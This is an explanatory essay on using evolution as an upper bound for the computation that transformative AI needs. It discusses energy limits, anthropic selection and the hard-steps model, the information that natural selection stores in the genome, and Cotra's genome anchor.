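1. A human body contains about 10^28 atoms, and the post allows for 10^10 people.
2. A further factor of 10^6 covers other life and the environment, which makes 10^44 atoms.
3. Each atom takes 1 FLOP/s, for 10^16 seconds.
4. The total is 10^60 FLOP, or 10^19 times Cotra's estimate.

The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, but multiplying its inputs gives the figures above. Ahuja and Schmidt also use 10^60 and suggest that 10^70 was probably a typo.

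Even 10^60 is a poor upper bound. The factor of 10^6 is arbitrary, and the atoms it allows for would weigh only about a seventh as much as the Earth's atmosphere. One FLOP per atom per second is also far too low, as the post acknowledges. Programs that simulate molecules typically advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so a single FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75. Computing how each atom affects the atoms around it would raise the total further.

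The argument about DNA is right that selection acts on whole animals, but that doesn't mean an engineer has to simulate all their parts in equal detail. A search for intelligence has to measure how well a brain works, and for that purpose a single number for the blood supply could replace the heart. Meandering Moose does not expect AI developers to need anything close to the atomic total, and concludes mainly that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

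### A limit from sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt describe an approach by the researcher Ege Erdil that avoids choosing which parts of nature to count. Erdil asked how much computation the Earth's energy could have powered.

His calculation uses *Landauer's principle*, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Erasure takes a memory cell that could be in either of two states and puts it in a known one, which lowers the cell's entropy, or disorder. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they absorb heat. The minimum energy is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. Computation that never erases anything can in principle avoid this limit.

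Erdil starts from the most generous assumptions and then corrects them. The corrections below follow a slightly different order, which doesn't affect the result.

1. The Earth's energy budget, the energy it receives from the Sun and radiates back into space, is about 4 × 10^24 joules per year.
2. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures per year.
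3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, where each erasure takes a hundred times as much energy. This leaves 10^45.
4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which leaves 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP per year.
5. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves 10^37 to 10^39.
6. Evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37.

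Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The full range of his corrections gives 10^43 to 10^46, so 10^45 is fairly cautious.

Only the first four steps come close to a physical limit, and stopping there would give 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. The last two steps are judgements about how efficient living things are and how much of the Earth's energy they used for computation. The allowance in step 5 is about right for brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives a simple Landauer minimum of about 10^-19 joules for a FLOP on 32-bit numbers, which is 200,000 times less. But cells are much more efficient at some tasks, such as building proteins, where they come within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit. If the count includes cell chemistry,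 step 5 may remove three or four orders of magnitude too many.

The same paper estimates that current processors use about 10^-11 joules per FLOP. If they ran on the Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years, they would perform 4 × 10^44 FLOP, which is not far below Erdil's total.

### How Ahuja and Schmidt reach a smaller total

Ahuja and Schmidt kept the Earth's energy budget but replaced Landauer's principle with the efficiency of a human being. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth as a whole does, since most sunlight powers no information processing. Their estimate has an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP when based on the brain's energy consumption, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP when based on the energy in everything a person eats.

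The human brain's efficiency alone does not lead to these numbers. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 1.7 × 10^33 joules over 10^16 seconds. At the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, that energy would support about 9 × 10^46 FLOP, more than a million times their upper bound. According to their report, 23% of solar energy is reflected and the atmosphere absorbs another 29%, but subtracting both losses would only about halve the total.

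The report's detailed calculations are in a spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*. The size of the missing reduction can be reconstructed from the published results, but the spreadsheet may divide it into several steps.

| | Brain energy | Food energy |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight at human efficiency | 9 × 10^46 FLOP | 2 × 10^46 FLOP |
| Published upper bound | 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
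| Published best guess | 9 × 10^37 FLOP | 2 × 10^37 FLOP |

Assuming that a billionth of the sunlight went into computation gives exactly both best guesses, if the food version uses a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day. The upper bounds for brain energy and food both fit a share of seven ten-millionths, if the diet is lowered to 1,500 kilocalories a day for the food version.

So the upper bounds depend almost entirely on that small share of sunlight, and it looks too small. Seven ten-millionths of the sunlight is about 1.2 × 10^11 watts, enough to run six billion human brains. More than six billion people are alive today, and by the earlier count fish have 70 to 230 times as many neurons as all of them combined. If fish were about as numerous in the past as they are now, the bound of 6 × 10^40 could hold only if each fish neuron did less than about 1.5% as much computation as a human one. The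 best guess for brain energy is lower still, enough for about nine million human brains at any one time.

The estimates are close to Cotra's 10^41, but that is little reason to trust her figure more. They also depend on Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and using either end of his range, 10^13 to 10^17, would change them a hundredfold. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft. Erdil's 10^45 is a better choice for a cautious energy-based total.

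### Why the energy limit does not apply to a simulation

Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. Water runs down a hill without any calculation, but a computer simulating it in detail has to calculate the movement of every part of it repeatedly, and each calculation uses energy. The energy in the stream is therefore a poor guide to how much computation the simulation needs.

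The same could be true of brains. Carlsmith thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that matching a human brain would require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. At the Landauer minimum of 10^-19 joules per FLOP, a computer running at 10^21 FLOP/s would use 100 watts to do what the brain does with 20. This would be consistent with the laws of physics, and would mean that neurons get some results directly from the behaviour of electricity and chemicals that a computer has to calculate.

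At the same minimum, a simulation of atoms that took 10^60 FLOP would use 10^41 joules, which is all the energy the Earth receives in 25 million billion years. Evolution needed less than a billion years of sunlight to get from the first neurons to humans, because the atoms moved without anyone having to compute their paths. Even if Erdil's 10^45 is a sound limit on how much information living things processed, an engineer who had to reproduce their chemistry would need far more.

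## Could Earth have been lucky?

Even if 10^41 FLOP were right, it would be the computation used by a single run that happened to succeed. Another planet like Earth might go through the same number of brain operations and still have no animal more intelligent than a fish by the time its star made it uninhabitable. We can't infer from Earth's success how often evolution produces general intelligence, because of an *observation selection effect*: every civilisation finds that evolution produced it, however rarely that happens.

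In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so the fact that bats and dolphins have it is evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because people couldn't live on a planet where intelligence hadn't evolved.

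Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. Whether human existence alone is evidence for either possibility depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy.

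### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, called the *reference class*, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) is the further assumption that, other things being equal, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

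Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and then you learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

| | Before you see the number | After you see the number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
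| SSA with SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

On SSA, a low number is evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number if the coin lands heads, but only 1% of people do if it lands tails. SIA starts by favouring tails because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and the evidence from the low number then cancels this out.

Under SSA, the fact that humans exist is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then in both scenarios all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved. SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because that many times more planets would have observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10^976 to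 one. SIA does leave some room for luck. Shulman and Bostrom think it allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, partly because a few advanced civilisations could run simulations containing most of the observers like us.

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random phone number for heads or a hundred for tails. If your phone rings, tails is more likely. But you would have existed whether or not the show called, and it is less clear that you can reason the same way about your own existence, as if it were something that might not have happened to you.

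Critics also object that SIA leads to very strong conclusions from almost no evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain of it. A commenter in an online discussion, *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, replied that this shows a need for care with infinity rather than a fault in SIA. Those who reject SIA need evidence from the details of evolutionary history to judge whether Earth was lucky.

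### Clever animals on other branches

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and everything it depended on, evolved at least once on our planet, but not that anything evolved twice. *Convergent evolution*, in which lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability was not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue, relative to body size, than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate visually. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be about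 as intelligent as non-human great apes.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the development from primitive nervous systems to brains like these probably did not take extraordinary luck. That development took up more than half of the time since the first neurons, even if those appeared as much as a billion years ago. Luck could still have played a part before or after it.

All these animals inherited neurons from the same wormlike ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had a rare type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the lineages' common ancestor already had.

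No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that would never scale up to it, much as a chess program can beat any person without being a step towards general intelligence. However, the lack of a second human-level species is weak evidence that the last stage of evolving such intelligence is hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are the dominant tool users, so the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

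### What the dates reveal

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests Earth was lucky. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another billion or so, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter saw no connection between the pace of biology and the lifetime of the Sun, so he thought it would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. He concluded that it usually takes far longer. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to do so late.

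Carter treated evolution as a series of necessary steps. A step is *hard* if its average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, set out the mathematics. If a step takes *a* years on average and only *T* years are available, with *T* much smaller than *a*, the chance that it happens in time is about *T*/*a*. For *n* such steps in a fixed order, the chance is about

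*T*^*n* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ),

where *n*! is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance of success by 2^*n*. The same model has described the timing of cancer since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven hard mutations in one cell, which is extremely unlikely for any particular cell, but a person has about 3 × 10^13 cells.

On planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps all take about the same time on average, however hard they are. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Very few people finish, and those who do typically spend 15 to 20 minutes on each of the three hardest locks. They would spend about as long on a lock that took a million years on average. The time left at the end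 of the hour has the same average too, so if *n* hard steps are completed within an available time *T*, each step and the leftover time average *T*/(*n* + 1).

This lets us estimate the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's habitable period as 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, giving 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which by the same formula suggests about twelve. They use six as a middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible. Carter originally proposed only one or two, because he expected Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years. He later revisited the problem in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

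The dates do rule out luck having steadily sped up the evolution of intelligence through hundreds of hard steps. If there were *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that finished within the first 80% of the available time would be 0.8^*n*. That is 21% for seven steps, but only about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred.

But we can learn almost nothing from the dates about how hard each step was, and some kinds of luck would not affect the dates at all. Hanson and colleagues describe *try-once* steps, which succeed or fail immediately and allow no second attempt. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve on a planet always spreads and blocks any alternative. If only one in a million planets gets a type that can develop into a human-like brain, the history of a lucky planet would still look ordinary.

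### The step from apes to humans

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. In an online question, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil suggested that the change from apes to humans was too fast to be a hard step at all, though he was unsure.

The last step that produced observers could have been hard even though it was recent. Observers always live after that step, and if it was hard, they may well live soon after it. Carter's original two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. Two hard steps in the last 6 million years would be surprising, however. If there were six in all and the last has just happened, the chance that another falls within that period is about 0.7%.

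The more useful evidence is how long the step had been possible before it happened. If only apes could take it, and suitable apes had existed for 10 million years, a hard step would happen that quickly in only about 1% of successful histories, again assuming six steps. This counts strongly against a hard step that only apes could take. If any clever mammal or bird could have taken it, it may have been possible for 100 to 300 million years. A hard step would happen within that time in 11% to 30% of successful histories, so the wait would not be surprising.

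A rare change in brain design remains possible if many kinds of animal could have undergone it. A step that could be tried only once would be compatible with any dates. Some of the difference between apes and humans comes from culture, so it is also uncertain how much lies in the brain itself.

### Turning luck into computation

If each rerun of evolution succeeds with probability *p*, an engineer needs 1/*p* runs on average, so the expected computation is the original estimate divided by *p*. A one-in-ten chance raises the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^42. Under Hard Intelligence, with *p* at 10^-1000, it would be 10^1041. Erdil recognised that this could make the evolutionary estimate worthless as an upper bound, because the selection effect makes it very difficult to say how small *p* might be.

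He estimated *p* from Hanson and colleagues' model, a proposed explanation for why we see no civilisations spreading through space. In his reading, such civilisations start about a billion light years apart, and a region of that size contains around 10^20 planets. With one success per 10^20 planets, starting again after every failure would take 10^61 FLOP.

But an engineer could let one run continue instead. John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author) pointed out that *N* separate runs are much less useful than one run *N* times as long. In the hard-steps model, a longer run keeps every step it has completed, and its chance of success grows as *T*^*n*. Raising that chance from 10^-20 to near one takes a run about 10^(20/*n*) times as long. The table assumes the computation per year stays constant.

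| Number of hard steps | How many times longer | Total, starting from 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 10^6.7 | 10^47.7 |
| 6 | 10^3.3 | 10^44.3 |
| 12 | 10^1.7 | 10^42.7 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil settled on an adjustment of between zero and six orders of magnitude, giving 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The upper end is a little below the result for three steps. The lower end applies if everything relevant to general intelligence appeared in the last 10 million years and none of it was a hard step. They note that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

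They also depend on the steps being about equally hard. Suppose instead that five steps each had a one-in-ten chance and the sixth had a chance of 10^-15. The combined chance is still about 10^-20, but the run now has to be about 10^15 times longer, because the five easier steps soon finish and the sixth takes up all the remaining time. So 10^3.3 is roughly the smallest possible factor for six steps. We can't learn from the dates whether the true factor is much larger, because hard steps take similar times on successful planets whatever their difficulty.

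The adjustment is smaller because the 10^41 FLOP figure counts computation only from the first neurons onward. A rerun from that point would not have to repeat any luck in the origin of life or of complex cells. Six hard steps would be about 800 million years apart on average, so probably no more than one or two fell within the history of nervous systems. If none did, the hard-steps model requires no adjustment.

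The figure of 10^20 is the number of planets for each civilisation that spreads through space, but many civilisations may never do so. If one in 10,000 does, human-level intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^16, and the factor for six equally hard steps falls to 10^2.7.

A longer run would not help with a try-once step. If the first nervous system on a simulated planet is of the wrong type and blocks all the others, the engineer has to start again, so the full factor of 1/*p* applies to that step.

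### A history without hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether humans needed such luck. They reject Carter's assumption that if intelligence was easy to evolve, little could have delayed it. They argue that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the earlier stages, such as complex cells and animals. In their account, each stage could evolve only after conditions changed, for instance after oxygen built up, and humans appeared fairly soon after the Earth became suitable for them.

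The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these steps were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

Some evolutionary events that seem to have happened only once may have happened more often, with the evidence since lost. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and that cell's descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. This event long seemed unique, but a group of amoebas called *Paulinella* did something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three such species. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

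One evolutionary success can also prevent or eliminate others. The first organisms to make oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones before those had perfected the chemistry. The oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life first arose, so life could not easily start again. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and our species may then have driven the others, such as Neanderthals, to extinction. Researchers still debate what happened to the Neanderthals.

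Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepting that any one of the transitions might have been delayed until conditions were right. He objected that their account explains neither the even spacing of the transitions, with gaps similar to the time the Earth has left, nor the apparent emptiness of the universe.

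The spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. The gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. In the hard-steps model, the gaps are equal only on average, and their standard deviation should be nearly as large as their mean. The actual gaps are more regular than the model would usually produce. Researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidates, so the even spacing of those candidates is less impressive.

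The lack of visible alien civilisations is harder to explain without hard steps. If there were none, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, as Mills and colleagues themselves predict. Hanson argues that some step between our present stage and a civilisation visible from far away would then have to be extremely unlikely. That would be bad news for our future, but it would not increase the computation needed to reach human-level intelligence.

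If Mills and colleagues are right, a rerun under suitable conditions would have a good chance of success, and the 10^41 FLOP would need little or no adjustment for luck. An engineer could save computation by providing those conditions from the start instead of simulating the long waits for them. Their account also predicts that many Earth-like planets have atmospheres like those Earth has had at different stages of its history, perhaps depending on the planet's age, and astronomers may be able to test this.

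## How much information did selection store in the genome?

The estimates so far measure the computation that went into evolution. Another approach is to measure the lasting changes that selection made to DNA, which survive even though the brains of past animals are gone. The human genome holds about as much data as a compact disc, so 10^41 FLOP seems like an excessive amount of computation to produce it.

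### From letters to bytes

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each base pair is one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes (MB). Some people say 3 gigabytes because an ordinary text file uses a whole byte, or eight bits, for each letter, when two bits are enough. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

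The 750 MB is the genome's capacity, and much of it may hold nothing useful. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put the human genome at about 700 MB and note that this is typical of mammals, fish and flowering plants. Flowering plants have no brains, so genome size is a poor guide to intelligence. At least 7% of the human sequence is under *purifying selection*, meaning that small changes there usually reduce survival or reproduction. Seven per cent of 700 MB is 49 MB, enough for the text of about 80 books.

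Peck and Waxman think this way of counting is unreliable, because a letter can matter today without selection having chosen it. They use a standard mathematical model of evolution in which the value of one letter may depend on others, an effect called *epistasis*. If the letters don't interact, selection eventually corrects all of them, which means changing about 75% of a random starting genome. If every letter affects the value of every other, a population stops improving after about ln(3*L* − 1) beneficial mutations, where *L* is the length of the genome. For a bacterium with 5 million letters, that is about 17 mutations. Any further single change would make the bacterium worse off, so every letter is now under purifying selection and the count gives 10 million bits, even though all but about 17 of the letters are still random.

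Real genomes lie between these extremes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection changes the odds of each possible outcome. Selection contributes 2*n* bits if it determines *n* letters exactly, and less if it only makes some letters more likely. By this measure, the regions under obvious selection probably contain fewer than two bits per letter, because several sequences can often do the same job. The rest of the genome could still contain a good deal of information in total from many slight biases. The true amount could therefore be above or below 49 MB, but one genome cannot hold more than 750 MB.

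### The price of a bit

Dividing the historical total by the capacity of the genome gives

10^41 FLOP / (6 × 10^9 bits) ≈ 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit.

If bringing one human brain from infancy to peak productivity takes 10^24 FLOP, each bit took as much computation as doing so for 17 million people. If only 49 MB counts, the figure is about 15 times higher.

This overstates the waste, because the 10^41 FLOP covers the brains of all animals, while the 6 × 10^9 bits cover the genome of only one species. Selection stored information in other species' genomes too. Counting only our ancestors, at roughly 10^38 FLOP, lowers the ratio to 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP per bit. Even so, selection stores very little information from a lot of brain activity. A fish may spend years seeing, swimming and avoiding predators, but this affects selection only through how many descendants the fish leaves, which also depends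 heavily on luck.

A short answer can still take a long time to find. The code of a six-digit combination lock contains only about 20 bits, yet someone trying codes in random order needs half a million attempts on average. If the lock clicked whenever a digit was right, 60 attempts would always be enough, a saving like that in Moravec's search by stages. The computation needed to find each bit therefore depends on how much each attempt reveals, and nobody knows whether an engineer could use less computation to get the hints evolution had. The size of the genome does set a minimum number of tests. A test with only two possible results reveals at most one bit, so finding 6 × 10^9 independent bits that way would take at least 6 × 10^9 tests.

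### How fast selection can add information

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines the information in a genome by how unlikely the genome would be to arise by chance. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a better variant of a gene. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of spreading to the whole population. If selection makes it spread, the genome gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

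The spread has a price, because individuals without the variant must leave fewer descendants. Kimura measured this loss of fitness as the *substitutional load*, *L*ₑ, and derived the rate of gain:

*H* = *L*ₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L*ₑ bits per generation.

Kimura estimated the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, this comes to 1.4 × 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appeared. He gave the total as around 10^8 bits, or about 12 MB.

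A single family shows where such limits come from. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, and on average only two can go on to reproduce if the population is to stay the same size. Selection therefore cuts the possibilities to an eighth, which is three halvings:

log₂(16 / 2) = 3 bits.

Selection would provide all three bits only if every death depended on genes. If accidents killed eight of the children at random, selection could act only on the other eight, which leaves two bits. These bits are the total for all the genes, and some of the selection goes into removing new harmful mutations.

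R. P. Worden's 1995 "speed limit for evolution" applies the same reasoning to any part of an organism, such as its brain. Selection on that part limits how fast the information expressed in it can grow, and Worden put the limit at a small fraction of a bit per generation in typical cases. He argued that sexual reproduction doesn't remove the limit.

The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In his model, a population that varies only by mutation gains up to about one bit per generation, but one that also mixes its genes through sex can gain around √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. If a genome has 10,000 bits, each either right or wrong, random genomes have 5,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population reproduces, the parents average about 40 more right, and their children keep that gain while mixing the genes into new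 combinations. Selection can then act on thousands of bits at once. Without sex, good mutations that arise in different individuals cannot be combined, so they compete with each other.

Worden objected that MacKay's model adds up the effects of separate genes, an assumption he considered too unrealistic to apply to any living thing. This is again a disagreement about epistasis. If a gene is useful only alongside certain other genes, mixing can break up good combinations as well as create them.

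Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit that doesn't require genes to act separately. They define the cost of selection in one generation as

*C* = Σ *x*ᵢ *w*ᵢ log₂ *w*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the share of the population with genome *i* and *w*ᵢ is that genome's reproductive success relative to the average. In the family of 16, an eighth of the children have eight times the average success and the rest have none, so *C* = 1/8 × 8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as before. The information gained per generation is then at most

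*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the population size and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 when selection acts on both parents.

This limit is larger than Kimura's and Worden's by a factor of about *N*. Hledík and colleagues explain that the earlier work left out chance. If only the carriers of a variant reproduce, it takes over in one generation, but the gain is only one bit per unit of cost. If carriers have only a slight advantage, random changes in frequency can account for most of the variant's spread, and selection only has to make that spread more likely. The gain can then approach *N* bits per unit of cost.

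In a population of 10,000 where half the members leave 10% more offspring than average and half leave 10% fewer, *C* is 0.0072. The older limits therefore allow less than a hundredth of a bit in that generation, while the newer one allows about 145 bits.

Hledík and colleagues use the illustrative values *N* = 10^4, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03, which allow 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains. The table applies each rate to the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, assuming 20 years per generation.

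| Rate or limit | Bits per generation | Bits in 300,000 generations | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 × 10^4 | 11 kilobytes |
| MacKay, mutation only | 1 | 3 × 10^5 | 38 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, example | 600 | 1.8 × 10^8 | 22 MB |
| MacKay, with sex | about 77,000 | full after 77,000 generations | 750 MB |

The last row uses the entire human genome for *G*. Under that assumption, selection would have filled the genome within about 1.5 million years. This is hard to believe because it requires every letter to affect fitness and useful variants of every letter to be available.

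The 22 MB is probably too high as well. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, an online review of the dispute, humans and chimpanzees are about 95% genetically similar. A 5% difference is about 150 million letters, or 3 × 10^8 bits, and roughly half of the changes must have happened in the chimpanzee lineage. That leaves 1.5 × 10^8 bits, or 19 MB, for the human lineage, and many of those changes probably had no effect on fitness. So selection may have added between a few kilobytes and several megabytes as apes evolved into humans, and only part of that affects the brain.

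Selection also has to protect stored information from mutation. Hledík and colleagues find that under strong selection, a population can maintain about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 10^-8 per letter, roughly the human figure, that is 7 × 10^7 bits, or 9 MB. Under weak selection the result is *N*/(μ(1 + 4*N*μ)), about 10^12 bits for a population of 10,000, which is far more than the genome can hold. The online review reports the biologist George Williams's argument that most organisms reached their limit long ago, and that mammals need not be more complex than dinosaurs were. If he was right, much of later evolution replaced old information instead of adding to the total.

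These limits help explain why each bit took so much computation, though none of them concerns computation directly. Ten thousand people with brains running at 10^15 FLOP/s perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a 20-year generation. At 600 bits per generation, each bit takes 10^25 FLOP, and at Kimura's rate each takes 2 × 10^28. An engineer could in principle use less computation per bit by running tests that reveal more than who survived.

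### Rules for growing a brain

The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Listing them in the genome would take about 37 bits per synapse to identify which of 10^11 neurons it leads to. The full list would need at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits, over 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even a single bit per synapse, to mark it as strong or weak, would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

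The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to list every synapse in its nervous system. Identifying one of the worm's 302 neurons takes nine bits, so a list of its 7,500 synapses would need fewer than 70,000 bits. The genome has room for 2 × 10^8 bits, enough to store the list almost 3,000 times.

The human genome can't specify each of the brain's connections separately, so it has to rely on rules it can reuse. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. A rule might make one type of cell grow towards a chemical that another type releases, or repeat the same small circuit across a whole region of the brain. Other rules determine how a synapse changes with experience, so much of the detail comes from learning after birth. Animals can still be born knowing a lot, because a short rule can produce elaborate behaviour if it produces the right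 wiring.

The genome's small size, 750 MB, suggests that whatever evolution discovered about building a general learner can be written down briefly. But a genome works only inside a cell that can read it. The cell's machinery, the mother's body and the physics of growing tissue all help turn DNA into a brain, and the 750 MB doesn't describe them. An engineer would have to supply an equivalent before a file of that size could be useful.

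### Cotra's genome anchor

One of the hypotheses in Cotra's report asks what training would take if engineers could also search among compact descriptions. She assumes a model that runs on about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, but has only 7.5 × 10^8 *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is one parameter for each byte of the genome. Her formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α,

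where *F* is the computation per second, *H* is the length of a trial in seconds and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α describe how the number of trials grows with the number of parameters, and she estimated them from existing neural networks.

Cotra sets the length of a trial at one to 32 years, averaging about five, because selection acted on designs over a generation. These are years of the model's experience, which a computer could run through much faster.

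1. Five years is about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, so one trial takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. One trial per parameter would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP.
3. Her median estimate is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which implies two or three trials per parameter.

The result is about 30 million times lower than her evolution anchor and about 30,000 times lower than her estimate for an ordinary neural network trained on similarly long trials, which would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters.

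To save that much, training must extract far more information from each trial than natural selection does. If the parameters need to hold as much information as the genome can, two or three trials per byte means that each trial must provide about three or four bits. At Kimura's rate, an entire population takes more than ten generations to gain that much. The requirement is easier to meet if most of the genome is irrelevant. Cotra acknowledges that a more careful estimate would consider what fraction of the genome shapes the relevant features of the brain. With 49 million parameters instead of 750 million, the total would fall roughly tenfold.

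Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of 10% in her forecast. She was quite sceptical that researchers using the methods of 2020 could design such a compact architecture within a few years. In her model, each parameter takes part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with 1 to 100 operations per step in an ordinary network. Designing an ordinary network, with its many parameters, doesn't require much knowledge of how the brain works. Cutting the number of parameters by such a large factor would require much more specific knowledge and make the job more like conventional programming. Compact designs would also have made training much cheaper, so researchers had a strong incentive to find them, but they had not found any that worked as well. Even with the right rules for expanding a small file into a large brain, the usual training methods might fail to find a good file.

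Cotra found another interpretation more plausible. Engineers might train a network of ordinary size mostly on short tasks, which need little computation per example, and use year-long trials only to teach it abilities such as learning new skills efficiently. The genome would then indicate how many long trials they needed.

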